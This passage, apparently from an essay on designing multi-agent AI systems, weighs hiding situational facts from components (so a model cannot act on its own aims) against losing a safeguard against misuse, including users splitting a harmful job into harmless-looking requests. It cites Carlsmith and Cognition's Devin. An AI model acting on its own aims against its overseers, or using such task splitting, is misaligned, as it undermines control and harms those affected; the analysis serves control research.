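The same problem could arise inside the laboratory. Suppose an engineer who built the successor adds a rule to the marking scheme that counts long, cautious answers as correct, and the successor writes more of these than the current model. A labeller that sees only one transcript at a time will apply the rule faithfully, and the laboratory will retire the wrong model. If the labeller knew about the comparison, it might point out that the rule favours the successor.

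Scoping prevents only objections that depend on something outside the component's fragment, such as who will use the result, what it will be combined with, or whether the people it affects have agreed. Cognition's reviewer can still question unsafe code because the fault is in the code itself, and the reviewer may do so more readily because it never saw the instruction to write the code.

Withholding facts from a model removes an opportunity for it to act on its own aims, but it also removes a safeguard against people misusing it. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on which risk worries the designer more. A laboratory running an internal test with engineers it trusts has more reason to worry about the model. A company that sells access to the public also has to worry about its customers, who can divide a job among components whether or not the company wants them to.

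One way to keep some of the safeguard is to examine the purpose before anyone divides the work. A person, or a separate model that does none of the marking, could read the full plan and the marking scheme and approve or stop the job. That reviewer would know everything the laboratory wants to keep from the labeller, but would have little chance to influence individual labels. This fails if the person dividing the work has a harmful purpose, because that person will not submit an honest plan. The company providing the model would then have to recognize the purpose by combining separate requests that each look harmless, the same process that produces compositional leakage.

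### The pressure to share

Carlsmith expects developers to move towards systems with strategic awareness, and to automate more of the work that people now do around those systems, because both are useful and efficient. The builders' accounts partly support his prediction, although they concern context and automation rather than strategic awareness as he defines it.

The evidence is strongest for fuller automation. According to Yan, use of Devin among Cognition's largest customers grew about eightfold in six months. People who ran many agents then found that planning, managing and reviewing the work had become the slow part, and some wrote scripts so that Devins could manage other Devins. Cognition now offers a manager that divides large tasks, starts other agents and coordinates them. Like any model that divides up work, this manager needs much of the information about what the work is for,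 and it needs more as tasks grow from an afternoon's work to a week's.

The research trend also favours informed systems. If additional agents help less as models improve, as Kim and others found, developers will have less reason to divide tasks that one model can handle. Anthropic's latest advice is also to use fewer subagents. A single agent that does the whole job and fetches context as needed will come across many situational facts that a scoped component would never see.

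Developers mostly share situational facts because the facts are mixed in with task information, and separating the two takes effort. There is less evidence that they share them because the facts are useful. Yan's advice to pass on everything an agent has done is easy to follow, since a program only has to copy it. Scoping requires somebody to decide what each component needs, and orchestrator models do this badly. Even if situational facts didn't improve performance, a company in a hurry would probably let its components see them.

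Sharing context is not always more efficient, however. Long contexts are expensive and distracting, so builders already isolate searches, lookups and some reviews for commercial reasons. For these jobs, a designer who wants uninformed components can start with a common design and remove any remaining facts about their situation. The pressure Carlsmith describes is greatest for planning, advising and fitting many decisions together, where the components that most influence the result also benefit most from context.
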